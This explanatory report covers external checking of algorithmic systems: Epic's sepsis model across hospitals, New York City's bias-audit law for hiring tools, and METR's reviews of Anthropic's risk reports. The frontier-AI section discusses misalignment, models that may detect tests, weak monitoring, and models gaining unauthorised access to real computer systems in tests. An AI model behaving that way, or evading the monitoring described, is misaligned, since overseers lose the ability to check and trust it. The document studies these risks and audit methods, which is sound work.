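### Why results differ between hospitals

The original model did best in a 2019 randomised trial of nearly 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for about half of the patients, while the software recorded the other patients' alerts without showing them. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, patients whose alerts were visible typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital,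 compared with 22.5. The trial tested the effect of involving pharmacists as well as the model's score, because pharmacists also received the alerts.

The trial does not contradict the Michigan study, because the trial measured whether alerts helped patients, while the Michigan study measured how well the scores identified sepsis. The model may also have worked better in Cleveland. Two MetroHealth researchers later found that the model had an AUC of 0.77 in an emergency department, though they defined sepsis differently. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

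University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and laboratory results whether or not they have sepsis, so it is harder to tell which of them have it. An order for a blood test is also a stronger clue at hospitals where doctors order it only when they are worried than at those where they order it for nearly everybody.

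A model's results can also change within one hospital, which is known as drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before each health system's first case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts grew by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left sicker patients on average, but that alone would not have raised the total. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. Staff had to deal with the extra alerts during a pandemic, though some of the alerts may have been correct, since the study did not measure accuracy.

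### The revised model

Epic began developing a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The published study may have influenced the revision but did not start it. The new version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees and uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Each hospital can also retrain it on its own patients' data.

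Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
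|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC before onset of sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same patients, the original model had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%. The new model did better at every site, and its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted.

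The thresholds support Epic's argument that hospitals need to tune the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a common blood test is not back, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there.

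The new AUCs are also not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021. That study covered people admitted to hospital, while the new one included many short emergency visits, and a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to distinguish from one with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals, the new version had an AUC of 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department.

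Finally, alerts can make the system seem more accurate than it is. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a doctor who orders both because of an alert may turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small. Their study was not designed to show whether the new alerts save lives.

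### How a hospital can check such a tool

Mass General Brigham ran the new model silently, which kept alerts from influencing the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023. Between March and August 2024, it scored patients in another 198,494 encounters every 15 minutes, but no clinician saw the scores. A silent run gives a hospital local error rates before staff start to rely on the tool, but it cannot show whether alerts would help anyone.

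A hospital can use the results to choose an alert threshold. At a threshold of 9, the model would have caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all patients, with 11% of alerts correct. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct. Because the results depend on how sepsis is defined, a hospital also has to choose a definition before looking at them. Under three common definitions, the share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

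Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Their conclusion that accuracy did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before treatment therefore overstates the model's performance.

The system's AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. Similar AUCs do not guarantee similar error rates at a given threshold, as the COMPAS dispute showed, so a hospital should also compare missed cases and false alarms across groups. The AUC differed more between wards. For predicting sepsis in the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, so a hospital might reasonably use the alerts only in the emergency department.

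Once the alerts are in use, the hospital needs to watch for drift. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week and found no drift in the six months they studied. But calculating the AUC requires knowing who had sepsis, so counting alerts gives a faster warning. Before COVID-19, 9% or 10% of patients at the 24 hospitals had alerts each day. An alarm set at 12% would have gone off in the third week after the first case, when the share reached 15%. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week. A lower limit is also useful, because a change in how a laboratory labels its results could leave the model without data and make alerts disappear.

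Staff may also ignore the alerts. At one hospital described by CAP Today, they responded to only about 50% to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes. Even a model with very low error rates would do little good there until staff responded to more alerts promptly.

The hospital should also decide in advance who can switch the tool off, what would justify it, and how staff will look for sepsis while it is off. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that hospitals using AI are responsible for being able to disable alerts quickly. Disabling alerts gets harder as hospitals come to depend on them. The four health systems that tested the new model already relied on the alerts to care for patients, so they could not run both versions silently.

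### How many hospitals do this

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that includes continuing quality monitoring and checks for bias. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and cite a survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025. In that survey's data, from 2023, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models said they had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. Because the hospitals reported on themselves, the survey cannot show how thorough the checks were.

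Old models also stay in use. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new sepsis model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

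## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) looked for the audits on the websites of 391 employers a few months later and found them on 18. The study could not determine how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law, because it gives employers several legitimate reasons to publish nothing.

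### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules and enforces them. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and those rules cover a tool if it gives candidates a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, and if a computer at least helped choose which information counts and how much. Spreadsheets and spam filters are exempt. A program like the one at St George's, whose rules Franglen wrote himself, is probably exempt too. *Auditing Work*, a study of the people who carry out these audits, points out that the law does not cover weights a person sets by hand, even if they are deliberately discriminatory.

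The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. That means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law applies at every stage of screening, for jobs based at least part-time in a New York City office and for remote jobs attached to one. It does not apply when a recruiter uses software to search for people who have not applied.

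An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

The employer must then publish a summary on the jobs pages of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the rules do not require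 the employer to offer one, though some accounts describe this as a right to opt out.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who were selected. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

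| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 300 | 42 | 14% | 0.70 |

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. An employer below that threshold may have to justify its selection method. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance, confirms that the law requires no action after a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. One of the city's sample audits, for an imaginary "culture fit" score, has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

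Some tools score people without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This method works badly for an employer who interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and 250 in each group score above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1.00. If only the top 50 scorers get interviews, and 40 of them are from one group and 10 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

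Auditors make the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, much as *Gender Shades* did for sex and skin type. In the city's sample audit of a résumé screener, the ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratios vary more among the combined groups. Here are four of the 14 combined groups.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
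|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, her group's ratio would have been 0.90. Because ratios for such small groups are unstable, the auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate.

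### What a ratio of 0.70 leaves open

In the invented example with 800 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 3% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a margin of error for the ratio running from about 0.50 to 0.97. A smaller employer would learn much less. If it selected 10 of 50 people from Group A and 4 of 30 from Group B, the ratio would be 0.67, and one more selection from Group B would raise it to 0.83. The city has set no standard for statistical significance, and the published summary need not include a margin of error.

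Missing data can matter even more, because applicants may decline to state their sex or race and the rules forbid auditors to guess. Suppose another 200 people, 100 from each group, applied without stating their group, and the tool selected 40 of them. The true ratio would be 0.98 if 30 of those 40 belonged to Group B, and 0.60 if 30 belonged to Group A. The auditor would publish 0.70 in both cases, with a note that the calculation left out 200 people.

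The rules also let employers pool their data if they use the same tool. Suppose a second employer selected 400 of 2,000 people from each group. Together the two employers selected 500 of 2,500 from Group A (20%) and 442 of 2,300 from Group B (19.2%), a ratio of 0.96. The first employer could lawfully publish that ratio, even though the ratio among its own applicants was 0.70, provided it had given the auditor its data. The two employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job. Pooling gives small employers enough data for a meaningful calculation, but the result describes all the employers combined and can differ from the ratio at any one of them.

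Finally, the ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose people at random would have impact ratios close to 1, while a fair test of a skill the job requires might have a ratio of 0.70. A public comment in DCWP's *Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected to the first draft on these grounds, warning that ratios alone would give "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results". The law's method is practical, however, because an auditor can calculate selection rates as soon as the tool has made its choices.

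### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers checked everything the students found, and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

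The students found 18 audits (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit. Employers who hire Cornell graduates are not typical, and the researchers had added some employers to the list because those employers had already published audits, so the share of all the city's employers with published audits may well be lower. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

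Even published audits were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for one, and often confused bias audits with diversity reports or pay audits. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, since some posted the same one. These contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The published reports may not be typical, however. Auditors had told members of the research team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the study began. Pooling could also have raised some of the published figures. Another fifth of the ratios were missing because the groups were under the 2% limit,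 and most of these were for Indigenous people.

### Why an employer may lawfully publish nothing

Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right. An employer that publishes no audit might:

- use no such tool
- use one but give its score no more weight than some other criterion
- use one elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City
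- be unaware of the law
- be using the tool while it waits for an auditor
- have an audit and be hiding it

The first three are lawful and the last three are not, but an outsider cannot tell the six apart. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The second case is the hardest to check. Suppose two companies buy the same program to score applicants. One interviews people in order of score, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, so it does not need one. But if that company's recruiters have stopped reading applications and just agree with the score, it may be breaking the law without its managers knowing.

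Employers also have a financial reason to stay outside the law's scope. A published ratio of 0.70 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and Wright and colleagues argue that a federal discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. That threat may since have weakened. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against practices with unequal effects, regardless of the employer's intent, contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. But Local Law 144 leaves applicants' right to sue intact, and a low ratio would still help their lawyers.

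### What auditors said about the work

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people involved in these audits, out of 42 invited, and on 46 public comments on the rules. The interviews took place between July and December 2023. Members of the research team had helped write some of the comments, so they came to the subject with a position. Software vendors had generally called the draft rules too broad. Civil society groups wanted to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the test stayed.

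Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and has no obligation to share it. One auditor called the vendor the "only adversarial" party in the process and described having to be aggressive to get anything. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also caused problems. Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their software could not be biased. Another had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Interviewees said that some auditors inferred race and sex from names despite the ban on doing so.

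Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose their data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city requires an explanation if the data cover only certain dates or places, but readers of the summary can't check it. The same auditor disliked comparing every group with the one selected most often. American discrimination analysts traditionally choose which groups to compare before looking at the data. If the auditor picks the top group afterwards and that group is small, its high selection rate may be due to chance, making the tool look unfair to everyone else.

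Interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Many audited companies that were already their clients, and several sold advice on fixing the problems they found. Some saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Two thought that being paid for the audit could itself compromise independence. American law bars financial auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such rule. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the employer, which seems to conflict with the city's ban on auditors who work for the employer.

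### The state's review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP had received only two complaints in two years, according to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city's instructions may partly explain the low number,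 since they ask for the tool's name and type, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never gave notice of the tool.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Researchers had identified all 32 as having published audits, so the sample left out employers that had published nothing.

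Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and the law's text supports the Comptroller at least in part, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court without first receiving a complaint.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better records of complaints, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. With few complaints and no searches of its own, DCWP has little basis for saying that violations are not widespread.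 Timko and Schmidt, who summarise this response, work for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine gave a speech that stressed enforcing existing laws shortly before he appeared at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI in October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). If DCWP looked for violations itself, it would fill the gap that it had declined to close a year earlier.

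The law appears unchanged. In August 2026, the city's DCWP page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the 2021 law and the 2023 rules with no amendment. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them.

New York City requires employers to measure the outcomes of their hiring tools, while Illinois restricts the outcomes themselves. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has banned uses of AI in employment decisions that discriminate and has required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

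### Failed, unfinished or too narrow?

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless". Groves and colleagues also concluded that it had failed to create an effective system of audits. By late 2023 it had clearly failed to inform applicants, since trained students could seldom find an audit, and none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood a ratio of 0.70 would not know whether the employer's human recruiters were any fairer. Nobody measured discrimination by these employers before and after the law took effect, so it is not known whether the law has reduced it.

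One person Groves and colleagues interviewed was more forgiving, and compared the law to a first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but makes the next ones better. Others said it had prompted clients to document their AI systems and had given ordinary staff a say in how their company used them. These interviewees sell audits and advice, and two said the advice paid better, so they have a financial interest in this view. Wright and colleagues, who don't have that interest, partly agree. They think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

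Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools even though the city was barely enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools keeps any bias in the software out of hiring, but it returns the decision to recruiters. They may be biased themselves, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were, and no law requires anyone to audit them.

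A third criticism is that the law is too narrow, even if every employer complies. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and the law does not apply to software that assigns work or disciplines staff. One local coalition opposed the law because it left out these uses. Auditors could calculate impact ratios for older and younger applicants as they do for men and women, but employers would have to collect applicants' ages.

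The lack of published audits from most employers would be easier to fix. Wright and colleagues propose that the law should cover any tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and that employers should file their audits in one public place. An employer known to use such a tool for jobs in the city would then be breaking the law if its audit were missing from the public file.

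## Outside review of frontier AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests such models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. By then six companies had promised the White House that outsiders would audit them. In December the six companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, but set no date for finishing an audit.

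### Why a general-purpose model is harder to audit

Epic's sepsis model predicted whether each patient would develop sepsis, and the patient's record later showed whether the prediction was right. People use general-purpose models to write software, explain contracts or plan experiments, and many of these tasks have no agreed right answer. An auditor can test only a small sample of such a model's uses.

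Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3 ÷ n, so 3,000 clean tests support a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests. Supporting a claim of less than once in a million would take about three million clean tests. Even at one failure in a million, a model that handled 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when users keep finding new uses.

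Models also change often, so an auditor's results can go out of date. Builders of coding agents had complained of the same problem, that a supplier's update could make their earlier test results useless. A company's own staff may use a model long before customers do, so a check at release can also come too late. In a June progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looked much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing each model at its public release.

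The auditor has to check the company's safeguards as well as the model. These may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, a separate program that screens requests, and staff who review suspicious accounts. Sending test questions to the finished product does not show which safeguard worked, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Safeguards can also fail without the company noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in one of its screening programs for chemical and biological risks.

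### Answers that depend on who is asking

In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research group that studies the behaviour of AI models, reported that models answer somewhat differently depending on who appears to be asking. A test result therefore applies to the kind of user the auditor presented to the model, and other users may get different answers.

Suppose a model gives bad advice to 2% of adults and 8% of teenagers, and a tenth of its users are teenagers. Its overall rate is (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 8) = 2.6%. An auditor whose test questions all sound like an adult's would report 2%, which is close to the overall rate but a quarter of the rate for teenagers. Two auditors could also get different results from the same model, without either making a mistake, if they described the user differently.

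Auditors can deal with much of this by adapting the old résumé experiments. They can send the same question many times and change only what the model is told about the person asking. They would still have to judge which differences in the answers are faults, since a nurse and a child who ask about a drug dose should not get the same answer.

Some models can detect that they are being tested, which is harder for auditors to correct for. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that this may happen more often than it believes. Transluce's finding gives auditors another reason to compare their tests with records of real use, which only the company can supply, though it does not show that models behave better for auditors.

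### METR's first reviews

METR published its first review of Anthropic, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of two Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR read the argument with and without the passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public version.

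METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic then revised the text, and METR (2026) reviewed the revised version.

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model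 could not do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, which METR also reviewed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

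### The claim METR examined in October

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second company-wide risk report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

The argument combines claims about what the models can do, what they tend to do, and what would stop them. The table paraphrases the main claims from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

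| Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities that they can use covertly | Unlikely |
| Models have severe misalignment across most situations that Anthropic has not found | Very unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about | Low expected harm |
| Harm from severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low expected harm |
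| Safeguards would limit a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would limit a catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment across most situations | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic bases the "very unlikely" in the second row on four weaker judgements. It considers such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models, and separately based on its tests of the current ones. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with deliberately harmful training, and separately based on its knowledge of how it trained the current models.

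Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a model has a hidden fault, and each piece of evidence divides those odds by three. Four independent pieces reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a chance of about 1%. If all four would miss the same kind of fault, they count for no more than one piece, and the odds fall only to 1 to 3, a chance of 25%. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several pieces of evidence at once.

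### What METR saw and concluded

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the risk report, so they could check whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence accurately and completely.

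The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the 186-page public version would therefore have overestimated one of the main safeguards.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But Jurkovic and colleagues gave most of the credit to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

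The grounds matter because they determine how long the conclusion will last. As a simplified illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims. Suppose also that such a model would have a 1% chance of being capable of a catastrophe, and that the safeguards would fail half the time. The risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

If the next model is just as likely to have harmful aims and works under the same safeguards, but has a 20% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 in 100 even though the company's safety work has not become worse. A conclusion based on strong safeguards would have been more likely to hold for the next model.

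Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but allowed it to be published in full, including the criticism. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor changes, including to the wording, but did not alter any conclusion. By the time the review was published, Anthropic had promised METR better terms.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company should let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the proposal. His *We Must Pace the Frontier,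 Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law that would require such evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that under the new terms the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions, though it can still remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

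Preparing to share records with METR proved useful even before METR had examined any of them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and had found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to send to METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth case (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

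The team's first results, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public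 statement was consistent with the central estimate, but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

Reviewers' better access did not give the public more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, especially for a company that has called for AI development to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

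As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. This is a real loss because METR thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

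### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to decide which of these arrangements should be called audits. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous checking by a third party that uses deep, secure access to private information. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security, and compares its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Several of the paper's many contributors have a stake in the subject, since three work for METR and the lead author works for AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

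They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels the auditor has to take less on trust, but a company with a level 4 audit is not necessarily safer than one with a level 1 audit.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI |
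| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, and wider coverage of systems, staff and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review relied on Anthropic's own account, as reviews at the lowest level typically do. The November assessment came closer to level 2 in its access, but it covered only one question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Neither METR nor anyone else could rule out that a determined company had deceived its auditors.

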